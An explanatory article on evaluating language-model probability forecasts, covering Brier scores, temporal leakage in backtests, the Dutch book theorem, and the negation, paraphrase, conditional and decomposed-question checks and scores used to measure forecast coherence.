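# Testing language model forecasts with negated, reworded, conditional and decomposed questions

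## Why related forecasts can be checked before the outcome is known

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely a stated future event is. Weather services, bookmakers and economists have long made such forecasts, and researchers now ask for them from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, too. The model receives a question with a deadline and a rule for settling it, and replies with the probability of "yes". One question in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), dated July 1, 2026, asks whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The question resolves (receives its final answer) with a release from the Office for National Statistics on August 13.

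The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a model gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and only the first happens, the squared differences are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and the score is about 0.16. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

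A forecaster who thinks an event has probability q but reports p expects a Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², where lower is better. This is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. Comparing scores across different sets of questions is less safe. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a set of 100 questions, half about coin flips and half about rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly and gives 0.5 for each coin flip scores about 0.125. A forecaster with no insight into the rare events who cuts the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better overall score, about 0.10.

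A forecast about 2028 can't be given a Brier score until 2028, by which time the developer will probably have replaced the model. Most researchers therefore backtest, which means they take questions that have already resolved, pretend that the date is earlier, and score the answers immediately. The danger is temporal leakage, in which information from after the pretended date reaches the forecaster. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives an example. A model reading a 2021 statement by the committee that sets US interest rates does not have to infer that inflation is about to rise, because its training text includes commentary from 2021 and 2022.

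Using only questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text supposedly ends, is an obvious precaution, but it can fail. Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish these dates to tell users when answers may be stale, and do not guarantee them. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but it gave the correct date of a November 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping when the prompt said its cutoff was November. It may have guessed, since the press had discussed the visit in October. Paleka and colleagues also found questions whose answers can be inferred from their inclusion in a test. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" was a fair question in 2021, but in a 2025 backtest, which uses only resolved questions, the answer must be "no" because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

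Search engines can also leak answers into backtests. Many forecasting systems look up news before answering, and backtesters rely on date filters to hide later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, audited the filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions, with roughly 100 pages for each. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some publishers had updated an old page, and others had placed new headlines beside an old article. On 93 questions for which Google had returned at least one revealing page, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.242 with clean pages, hardly better than answering 0.5 throughout, and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly. The effect on an average backtest would be smaller, because the team chose only questions with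 a revealing page. The problem persists in *ForecastGym* (2026), where Google's Gemini scored 0.137 and 0.080 with date-filtered results from the search services Tavily and Exa, far better than even the prediction market's score on live evidence.

Researchers also can't simply measure the leakage and subtract it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better, relative to a human crowd, on the older questions, which is the pattern that auditors usually read as leakage. Models have legitimate knowledge of the months near their cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate it from memorised outcomes. Even a partial memory distorts the result. If leaked information moves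 a forecast halfway to the outcome, the squared error falls by three quarters. Backtests remain usable if the researcher has a reliable cutoff date or a suitable comparison model that never saw the leaked text, but often neither is available.

### Coherence and the Dutch book

Researchers can check forecasts against one another without waiting for the outcome. This lets them test a model on events that have not happened yet, whose outcomes cannot be in its training text. They check whether the forecasts are coherent, meaning that at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes agrees with all of them. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1, so forecasts of 0.7 and 0.3 are coherent, but 0.6 and 0.6 are not.

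A forecast can be treated as a fair price for a bet. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.6 would then pay $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If the model also gives 0.6 to the event not happening, a bettor can sell it both bets for $1.20. Only one of them will return $1, so the model loses $0.20 whether or not the event happens.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
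|---|---|---|
| Model pays for the two bets | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Bet on the event returns | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Bet on the negation returns | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Model's result | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The model loses 0.2 either way. A Dutch book is a set of bets at the forecaster's own odds that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. If both forecasts had been 0.4, the bettor would have bought both bets for 0.8 and collected 1.

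The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it in passing, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who proved it as a theorem in 1937. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states the theorem for finitely many events: no Dutch book exists against a set of forecasts if and only if some probability distribution fits them all.

If a probability distribution fits the forecasts, no Dutch book exists. Under that distribution, every bet at the forecaster's prices has an expected profit of zero, and so does every combination of those bets. A combination with an expected profit of zero cannot lose money in every outcome, as a Dutch book would.

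Geometry shows the converse, that a bettor can choose stakes that win against any incoherent forecasts, whatever the outcome. A pair of forecasts for an event and its negation is a point in a square. The coherent pairs form the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the point (0.6, 0.6) lies off it. The shortest path from the line to that point runs equally along both axes, so the bettor stakes the same amount on each bet. With more events, the coherent forecasts form a many-dimensional solid with flat sides, and the shortest path from the solid to any point outside it gives the winning stakes.

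The theorem is useful for testing because it is an "if and only if" statement. If a researcher searches every combination of bets and finds no sure profit, those particular forecasts meet every requirement of the laws of probability. The search uses only the forecasts and the logical relations between the events.

The theorem does not show that an incoherent forecaster will actually lose money. The forecaster can refuse to bet, or may never meet anyone clever enough to exploit the odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds that reversing the direction of every bet turns the sure loss into a sure gain. Philosophers still dispute whether the risk of a sure loss makes incoherent beliefs irrational. Testing language models doesn't require settling that dispute, because the models place no bets and the loss is used only as a sign that their probabilities are inconsistent.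 A sure loss shows that a forecaster is incoherent but not how incoherent, since multiplying all the stakes by ten also multiplies the loss by ten, as *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out. A measure of incoherence therefore has to limit the stakes in some way.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs inside it. Coherence also depends on which questions are asked. Adding events to a set can expose a conflict but never remove one, so a model that passes on ten questions may fail when an eleventh is added.

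Correct forecasts must be coherent because true probabilities are coherent. The true probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1, since exactly one of them will happen. If a model gives 0.6 to both, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. We can detect this years before the question resolves, though we can't tell from this check alone which forecast is wrong.

Coherence is not sufficient for accuracy. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question passes every negation check and gets a Brier score of 0.25, but the answers carry no information. A wider set of questions would expose this forecaster, because the answers for three candidates of whom exactly one must win would sum to 1.5. Other bad forecasters would pass however many questions the tester added. Andrews and Sarkar imagine one who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster gives 1 to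 every event that follows from the prediction and 0 to every event that conflicts with it, so the forecasts are perfectly coherent even though the prediction is absurd. A model that has memorised an outcome also passes, by giving 1 to what happened and 0 to what did not, so leakage can inflate the results of a coherence test too if the questions are old. The theorem does not establish whether more coherent models tend to be more accurate in practice, which is an empirical question.

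### The 2023 proposal

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied such checks to language model forecasts as part of a broader study of how people could find mistakes in a system whose answers they cannot grade. The paper proposed choosing inputs that are related in a known way, working out how the true answers must then be related, and looking for outputs that break that relation. For instance, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Software engineers already tested programs this way and called it metamorphic testing.

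The method was tested first on chess, where machines already outplay every human. The engine Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights cannot change who is winning, yet the engine's ratings of the original and transformed boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. Even a highly skilled engine can therefore contradict itself, though large contradictions were rare.

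For forecasting they wrote 380 tests comprising 1,220 questions and put them to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, in their March 2023 versions. There were four kinds of check:

- Negation: the probabilities of an event and of its not happening must sum to 1. One pair asked whether over half of the US Senate would be women in 2035, and whether half or less would be.
- Paraphrase: four wordings of one question must get the same answer.
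- Monotonicity: some quantities can move in only one direction. The model predicted the men's 100-metre record for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040, and the predicted time must never rise.
- Bayes' rule: the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of B times the probability of A given B, since both products are the probability that A and B both happen. In one test, A was a Republican victory in the 2024 presidential election and B was the party winning the popular vote.

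Each model reasoned in writing before giving a number, and the researchers took the median of several runs. They scored every test on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted a score above 0.2 as a strong violation. The rates below come from runs at temperature 0, where a model's output varies least.

| Check | Tests | Score | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
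| Negation | 175 | Distance of the sum from 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | Highest answer minus lowest | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | How far the ranking of the predictions departs from the required order | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | Square root of the difference between the two products | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on three checks but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues took the Bayes' rule result as a hint that complicated checks might keep exposing errors as models improve. The scoring weakens that reading. The Bayes' rule check compares two products, the probability of A times that of B given A, and the probability of B times that of A given B. The score is the square root of their difference, so a difference of just 0.04 reaches the 0.2 threshold for a strong violation. If a model gives 0.5 to both A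 and B, 0.8 to B given A, and 0.9 to A given B, the products are 0.40 and 0.45, and the score of about 0.22 counts as a strong violation. A negation pair has to miss its target by 0.2 to count as one. The table is therefore far better for comparing the two models on one check than for comparing checks with each other.

In many of its negation failures, GPT-3.5-turbo either overlooked the word "not" or reasoned correctly about the negated question and then gave the probability of the original event. GPT-4 handled negation correctly on these questions, so its 10.9% must have another cause.

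Some of the disagreement between forecasts for paraphrased questions is due to chance. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times instead of asking it in four wordings, about 6% of the tests produced a strong violation, compared with roughly 30% for paraphrases. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the change in wording. The researchers had checked the paraphrases by hand but acknowledged that a few might describe slightly different events.

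They also tried to make the answers more consistent by changing the prompt. When GPT-4 was told to write out the opposite question first and make the two answers sum to 1, its strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But its paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and its Bayes' rule violations from 58.8% to 68.6%. With only about 100 paraphrase tests and 50 Bayes' rule tests, these increases are too small to prove that the prompt did harm, but they give reason to doubt that getting a model to pass one check makes it coherent in general.

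Both models are long out of date and their percentages are now of historical interest, but Andrews and Sarkar still found incoherent forecasts across fifteen newer models in 2026. The method has outlasted its scoring, which two of the three original authors soon criticised in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024). They objected that the negation score gives the same penalty to forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 as to forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, and that scores from different checks had no common unit and so could not be added up.

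## Building linked questions and scoring the answers

A coherence test starts with an ordinary forecasting question, called the base question. The tester writes other questions that are logically related to it, checks that those relations hold, asks the model each question separately, and computes how far the answers are from coherent.

Paleka and colleagues give an example from the forecasting website Metaculus, "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?" The rules beneath the title say how the question will be settled. SpaceX must confirm the landing, and the people aboard must arrive alive and make at least one documented trip outside the spacecraft.

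The natural negation is "Will SpaceX fail to land people on Mars before 2030?" Its rules must give "yes" whenever the original's give "no". If a crew lands but never leaves the spacecraft, the original question resolves "no", so the negated one must resolve "yes". If the writer reverses only the title, neither question resolves "yes" in that case, and a sensible forecaster could give them probabilities that sum to less than 1.

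Dates cause the same trouble. In this example the deadline in the title is "before 2030", but under the rules a landing up to December 31, 2030 counts. If a tester wrote one variant from the title and another from the rules, their deadlines would be a year apart, and different probabilities for them would not be a contradiction.

A second base question makes more relations possible. For example, the paper also has a question about whether Russia will launch a crewed mission to the Moon before 2030. It can be combined with the Mars question to ask whether both events will happen, whether at least one will, or whether one will happen given the other. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write the titles and rules of the combined questions, while a program worked out the dates. They told GPT-4o that "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a request to pick one, and suggested "Will either of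 the following occur: (a) P (b) Q?" instead. It would have been simpler to list the two original questions under a logical formula, but the team worried that the unnatural format would change how models forecast.

Pairing questions at random produces odd combinations, such as SpaceX's market value given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. The team therefore had GPT-4o rate 2,000 candidate combinations from 0 to 10 on whether anyone might want to know the combined answer, and kept the highest-rated. Some of these still look far-fetched, such as a published set that links the space industry's revenue in 2027 to control of the US House of Representatives after the 2026 midterm elections. The test is still valid for such pairs because the laws of probability also hold for unrelated events, but few people would ask these questions.

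GPT-4o then checked each set and rejected those without the intended structure. For pairs in which one event should imply another, the prompt ruled out any implication that needed an extra assumption. One example in the prompt pairs "at least 50 percent of the world's population live in Asia by 2050" with Asia having at least 3 billion residents. This pair fails because the second follows from the first only if the world then has at least 6 billion people. A pair that defines an epidemic first as more than 15 infections per 100,000 people and then as more than 10 passes, because any outbreak that meets the first definition also meets the second. The weakness of this step is that GPT-4o also wrote the questions and was later one of the forecasters tested. If it misread something when writing a question, it could easily misread it again when checking.

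The tester asks each question in a fresh session so that the model cannot see its earlier answers and adjust the next one to match. This resembles ordinary use, in which different people ask related questions at different times. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out that separate calls create separate contexts, so the answers can disagree without violating the laws of probability. Testers add agreement as a requirement if they want to treat the answers as a view that doesn't depend on the wording. Andrews recommends giving the model the same role, such as a weather forecaster, throughout a batch because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree.

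### The ten relations

Paleka and colleagues test ten relations. In the table, A, B and C are events and p is the model's forecast.

| Check | Questions in the set | Rule for the forecasts | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | Either the event happens or it doesn't |
| Paraphrase | A; A in other words | The two are equal | Rewording a question doesn't change its answer |
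| Consequence | A; B, which A implies | p(A) ≤ p(B) | An event can't be likelier than something it guarantees |
| AndOr | A; B; both; either | p(A) + p(B) = p(either) + p(both) | Adding two events counts their overlap twice |
| And | A; B; both | p(both) is at least p(A) + p(B) − 1 and at least 0, and at most the smaller of p(A) and p(B) | Two events can't be likelier together than the rarer one alone, and two likely events must sometimes coincide |
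| Or | A; B; either | p(either) is at least the larger of p(A) and p(B), and at most p(A) + p(B) and at most 1 | Allowing a second way to succeed can't reduce the chance, and adds at most the second event's own chance |
| But | A; B without A; either | p(either) = p(A) + p(B without A) | "Either" splits into two parts that can't overlap |
| Cond | A; B given A; both | p(A) × p(B given A) = p(both) | For both to happen, A must happen and then B must happen too |
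| CondCond | A; B given A; C given A and B; all three | The product of the first three equals the fourth | The same rule with one more step |
| ExpEvidence | A; B; A given B; A given not B | p(A) = p(A given B) × p(B) + p(A given not B) × (1 − p(B)) | Today's forecast is the average of the forecasts one would make after learning whether B happened |

"Either" here includes the case where both events happen.

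Seven of the rules are equations and three (Consequence, And, Or) are inequalities, which are much easier to satisfy. If a model gives 0.5 to each of two events, A and B, any forecast from 0 to 0.5 for both happening passes the And check. If it also gives 0.6 to B given A, only 0.3 passes the Cond check. A higher failure rate on Cond than on And therefore doesn't show that the model is worse at conditional reasoning.

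Using several checks makes the test harder to pass by accident. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question passes Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence. That forecaster fails Cond, though, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. However, none of the ten checks covers a set of three or more events of which exactly one must happen, such as each candidate's victory in an election.

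### Three ways to build a test set

Paleka and colleagues wanted to compare coherence with accuracy, so most of their base questions had already resolved. They collected more than 500 questions that resolved between May 1 and August 15, 2024, from Metaculus and Manifold, a site where users trade on predictions. Of these, 242 passed a quality check.

The researchers made further questions from news articles published in July and August 2024. Language models turned 1,019 articles into 221 usable questions. Newspapers mostly report things that have happened, so questions drawn from them lean towards "yes". To counter this, the researchers had GPT-4o change the names and places. For example, a question about India's winter harvest of wheat and rapeseed became one about Pakistan's wheat and sugarcane. The AI search service Perplexity looked up the outcomes, with an error rate below 5% in the researchers'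 tests. This produced 2,621 resolved questions, and the researchers used 1,000 of them to measure accuracy.

Each forecaster except OpenAI's o1-preview then answered 500 sets of questions for each of the ten checks, 200 from the forecasting sites and 300 from the news. Because o1-preview was expensive to run, it answered only 50 sets per check. The forecasters were eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, none of which could search the web. Most of them answered under two prompts, giving only a number under one and writing out their reasoning first under the other.

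The team also released 3,000 sets built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. A developer could train a model to pass these particular checks, so the team suggests keeping some questions secret in future versions.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, started from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that regularly releases new questions. Their test set has 1,587 questions released between May 10 and July 5, 2026. Prediction markets supplied 243, and datasets such as Yahoo Finance and the economic database FRED supplied the other 1,344. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote up to three kinds of related question for each:

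- Complement: the event does not happen.
- Partition: two or more alternatives which, with the original, cover every possibility without overlapping.
- Nested events: a chain in which each event implies the next, such as a candidate winning by at least 5% and by at least 1%.

The average group has 7.2 questions, including the original. A language model judge approved 1,580 of 1,581 complements, 1,562 of 1,587 chains and 369 of 404 partitions. Partitions were evidently the hardest to write. Fewer than a quarter of the base questions got a valid one, so the partition scores cover a smaller and possibly unusual part of the test set.

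To check the judge, the researchers read 50 approved groups of each kind and found no mistakes, but the groups they didn't read could still contain some. If a fraction f of the approved groups were faulty, the chance of drawing 50 sound ones would be (1 − f)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when f is 5.82%, so the audit rules out a higher fault rate with 95% confidence. Pooling all 150 groups lowers the bound to 1.98%, but this assumes that the three kinds are equally common, and there were four times as many complements as partitions. For partitions, 5.82% is the safer bound, which allows about 21 faulty groups among the 369.

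A few faulty question groups can matter if the forecaster is good. Suppose 5% of the negation pairs in a test are not true negations, and sensible probabilities for each of those pairs add up to a total that is 0.5 away from 1. A perfectly coherent forecaster would then have an average error of 0.025. That is small compared with an incoherent model's errors, but it could be most of a nearly coherent model's score.

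The forecaster in this study was OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with a web search restricted to pages from before the question's release. It searched separately for every question in a group, so it could retrieve different articles for an event and for its complement. A mismatch between the two forecasts may therefore come from different evidence rather than a failure of logic. The user gets contradictory numbers either way, but the two causes would need different remedies.

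In a September 2026 paper, Andrews and Sarkar avoided faulty questions by building events out of numbers. They drew 50 trading dates between August 15 and December 23, 2025, and two stocks for each date, which gave 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, but not the company's name. The model then forecast which of four bins the next day's return would fall into: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 and above.

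Every event in the basic test is one of these bins or a combination of them. Four bins have 16 combinations, but the empty one cannot happen and the full one must, which leaves 14 events to ask about. The bins in each event show which events overlap, exclude or contain each other, so no model has to write a negation or judge whether it is correct. Larger versions ask about two stocks at once or up to four consecutive days, with 256 possible outcomes over four days.

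The team put the 14 questions for each stock-day to 15 models, and repeated them five times with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the model they studied most closely. Including all the variations, they collected 365,100 answers. The design can also cover the distant future. One version asks about the first trading day after the date's ten-year anniversary, on the condition that the stock is still listed.

Using bins of scaled stock returns makes the logic linking the questions certain, but it limits the test to a narrow subject. These questions are unlike the ones most people ask about elections or wars, and Andrews and Sarkar caution that their results may not carry over to other domains. Paleka's and Yuan's designs are closer to ordinary forecasting, but they depend on a language model understanding the logic of each question.

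### The negation gap and squared errors

The simplest score is the negation gap, the absolute difference between the sum of a negation pair's probabilities and 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 have a gap of 0.1, and so do 0.89 and 0.01. The gap is easy to understand and is in the same units as the forecasts. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measures violations of the negation rule for a model that outputs probabilities directly and for an ordinary language model.

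Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the error. A model biased toward "yes" that gives 0.6 to both halves of every pair has the same average gap as a model that gives 0.4 to both. A model that gives 0.6 to both in half the pairs and 0.4 to both in the others also has that average gap. Reporting the average sum alongside the gap would separate these cases.

Yuan and colleagues square the error instead. The score for a complement is (p(A) + p(not A) − 1)², and the score for a partition is the squared difference between the total and 1. Squaring makes large errors count for more, so an average of 0.01 could mean that every pair is off by 0.1, or that 4% of pairs are off by 0.5 and the rest have no error. Partition scores also tend to grow with the number of events. A forecaster who gives 0.5 to each of three exclusive events gets (1.5 − 1)² = 0.25, while one who gives 0.5 to each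 of five gets (2.5 − 1)² = 2.25.

The hinge score for nested events is zero if the forecasts never fall along the chain. Otherwise, it is the sum of the drops divided by the number of links. For example, the forecasts 0.2, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.6 have three links and one drop of 0.05, so the score is about 0.017. Dividing by the number of links stops long chains from scoring worse merely because they are long, but it also makes a single bad contradiction count for less. Because this score is not squared, its size cannot be compared with that of the complement or partition scores.

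### The log-market score

The two pairs with a gap of 0.1 show why Paleka and colleagues wanted a nonlinear score. In the pair 0.5 and 0.6, the second forecast implies a probability of 0.4 for the event, not far from the stated 0.5. In the pair 0.89 and 0.01, the first forecast implies a probability of 0.11 that the event won't happen, eleven times the stated 0.01. That difference would matter a great deal to someone buying insurance against that outcome.

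The arbitrage metric, or log-market score, builds on a type of prediction market that the economist Robin Hanson invented. An automatic market maker offers to trade at a quoted probability and changes the quote as people trade. As *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains, a trader who moves the quote earns the new quote's logarithmic score minus the old one's. A trader who raises the probability of an event from 0.5 to 0.6 earns ln(0.6/0.5), about 0.18, if the event happens, and loses ln(0.5/0.4), about 0.22, if it doesn't. Every trade moves the price against the trader, so nobody can keep repeating a winning bet at the same odds, and this limits the profit from a Dutch book.

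Paleka and colleagues imagine a separate market for each question, with the model's forecast as the opening price. Separate markets allow incoherent prices, which a single market maker covering all the outcomes would prevent. The score is the largest profit a trader can guarantee by moving the prices.

For a negation pair it has an exact formula. Let a be the forecast for the event and b the forecast for its negation. A trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p. The profit is then

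- 2 log p − log(a(1 − b)) if the event happens,
- 2 log(1 − p) − log((1 − a)b) if it does not.

Raising p increases the first profit and lowers the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal. Write s for √(a(1 − b)) and t for √((1 − a)b). The profits are equal when p = s/(s + t), and substituting this into either line gives the score:

−2 log(s + t) = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

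For 0.5 and 0.6, s is 0.447 and t is 0.548. They sum to 0.995, and the score is 0.010. The trader makes this profit by moving the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. For 0.89 and 0.01, s is 0.939 and t is 0.033. They sum to 0.972, and the score is 0.057. The trader moves these prices to about 0.966 and 0.034. The second price more than triples, which is a large correction on a logarithmic scale.

The Paraphrase score uses the same formula with b and 1 − b swapped, since the two forecasts should now be equal. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4 for the same event score 0.095, and the trader moves both to 0.555, their average in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)).

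Conditional questions need one more rule, because a question about B given A is void if A does not happen. A bet on a void question neither wins nor loses. If the model gives a to A, b to B given A and c to both, the score is

−2 log(√(abc) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c)))

This applies the Paraphrase formula to two estimates of the probability that A and B both happen, the product ab and the direct forecast c. If the forecasts are 0.5 for A, 0.6 for B given A and 0.4 for A and B together, the product is 0.3 and the score is 0.011.

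The formulas for the remaining checks are too unwieldy to use, so a program finds the answer by gradually moving all the prices in a way that raises the trader's profit equally in every possible outcome. It stops when no such move remains.

All the log-market scores are profits in the same unit, so a tester can add them up across checks. But the total gives more weight to larger sets of questions, because each extra question is another market in which to make a profit. For their 2028 questions, Paleka and colleagues also list a scaled score, which works out as the profit divided by the number of questions in the set. CondCond has a higher raw average than Negation (0.044 against 0.033) but a lower scaled average (0.011 against 0.016).

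The score is also very sensitive to probabilities near 0 and 1. If a model gives 1 to both an event and its negation, s and t are both zero and the score is infinite, which makes the average infinite however many other pairs there are. Giving small probabilities so much weight seems right if someone will act on the numbers, but if the model writes 0.01 as a loose way of saying "very unlikely", the score penalizes a habit of expression.

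### The frequentist score

Paleka and colleagues also use a frequentist score, which compares a violation with the random error of a careful but imprecise forecaster. They imagine that this forecaster simulates the world n times and reports the fraction of runs in which the event occurred. If the event's true probability is q, the report has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). If the forecaster runs separate simulations for an event and its negation, the two reports will rarely sum to exactly 1.

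The score divides the miss by the size of this expected error, leaving out n. For a negation pair it is

|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001)

The formula uses the forecasts in place of the unknown true probabilities, and the 0.001 prevents division by zero. The pair 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.143, while the pair 0.89 and 0.01 scores 0.303, because random error should be small when the true probability is close to 0 or 1.

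Paraphrase, AndOr and But follow the same pattern, with the miss on top and one term of the form p(1 − p) below for each forecast. The three inequality checks score zero if the rule holds. If it fails, the formula treats the forecasts that break it as though they should have been equal. The conditional checks multiply forecasts together, so an error in one forecast counts in proportion to the others:

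- Cond, with forecasts a for A, b for B given A and c for both: the miss is |ab − c|, and the term under the root is ab(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)) + c(1 − c) + 0.001.
- CondCond, with a, b and c for the three steps and d for all three events: the miss is |abc − d|, and the term under the root is abc(bc(1 − a) + ac(1 − b) + ab(1 − c)) + d(1 − d) + 0.001.
- ExpEvidence, with a for A, b for A given B, c for A given not B, and d for B: the miss is |bd + c(1 − d) − a|, and the term under the root is a(1 − a) + d²b(1 − b) + (1 − d)²c(1 − c) + (b − c)²d(1 − d) + 0.001.

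Each formula tests only one equation, so a set of answers can satisfy it and still contain other contradictions. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to A, 0.5 to B, 0.7 to both happening and 0.3 to at least one happening. The AndOr score is zero because 0.5 + 0.5 equals 0.7 + 0.3, but the answers are still inconsistent, since the probability of both events can't be higher than the probability of at least one.

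For small violations of the negation rule, the log-market score is roughly half the square of the frequentist score. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, half of 0.143² is 0.010. The same improvement therefore looks larger in the log-market score. If training reduced every frequentist score by 42%, the log-market scores would fall by about 66%. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports such a difference for a model trained on forecasting questions and tested on the 2028 sets. On the And check, its frequentist score fell by 42% and its log-market score by 75%. Over all ten checks, the reductions were 4% and 15%. Both scores were calculated from the same answers, so a percentage improvement in coherence means little unless the score is named.

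### Profit per unit stake

Andrews and Sarkar return to a bookmaker with fixed odds and limit the bettor instead. The bettor's stakes, counting bets for and against alike, can total at most 1. The score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee within that limit.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The third event happens exactly when one of the first two does, so its probability should be their sum, 0.7833. A bettor can trade bets that pay 1 if the event happens, priced at the model's probabilities. The bettor buys one third of a bet on each part for a total of 0.2611 and sells one third of a bet on the whole for 0.2722, which leaves about 0.011. If the return falls in either part, the bettor collects one third from that bet and pays out one third on the whole. If it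 falls outside both, nobody pays anything, so the bettor keeps the difference in every case.

With 14 events there are endless combinations of stakes, and a computer searches them with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best value of a quantity under linear constraints. Let pᵢ be the forecast for event i and bᵢ the stake on it, negative for a bet against. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The program finds the stakes that make the guaranteed profit G as large as possible, subject to two conditions:

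- Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ G for every outcome j
- Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

If the best G is zero, the forecasts are coherent by de Finetti's theorem, so the program needs no list of separate checks. It would detect the contradiction that the AndOr formula misses, because a bettor who sells half a bet on "both" at 0.7 and buys half a bet on "either" at 0.3 makes at least 0.2.

Andrews and Sarkar use linear programming to show that the score also equals the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, where the size of a change is the largest amount any one forecast moves. In the example, raising the two parts by 0.011 each and lowering the whole by 0.011 makes the parts add up to the whole. If some coherent set of forecasts is within a distance d of the model's on every event, then under those coherent probabilities the bettor expects to gain at most d per unit staked. A guaranteed profit can't exceed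 the expected profit, so it is also at most d. The minimax theorem from game theory shows that some set of bets guarantees a profit per unit staked equal to the smallest such d.

Because total stakes are capped, the same arithmetic error scores lower when it involves more questions. A negation pair that misses by 0.2 normally scores 0.1, since the bettor splits the stake in two. A ten-way partition that misses by 0.2 can score as little as 0.02. The score also reflects only the best available set of bets, so a model with one contradiction could score the same as a model with fifty. When Andrews and Sarkar combined the separate questions about two stocks, the score for the combination was the higher of the two individual scores.

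Limiting each bet separately would change this. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) cites a 2015 proof by De Bona and Finger that covers this case. If every limit is 1, the largest guaranteed profit equals the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them coherent. A negation pair of 0.5 and 0.6 then scores 0.1, the same as its gap, and contradictions in unrelated groups of questions add up. The drawback is that longer lists of questions tend to produce higher scores.

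### Why the scores rank forecasts differently

The table applies five scores to three negation pairs.

| Forecasts for A and not A | Negation gap | Squared error | Log-market score | Frequentist score | Profit per unit stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.05 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.303 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.288 | 0.10 |

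The pair 0.60 and 0.60 is the worst by the gap, the squared error and the profit per unit stake, but 0.89 and 0.01 is the worst by the log-market and frequentist scores. Two models could therefore swap ranks when the tester changes the score, particularly if one of them often gives forecasts close to 0 or 1.

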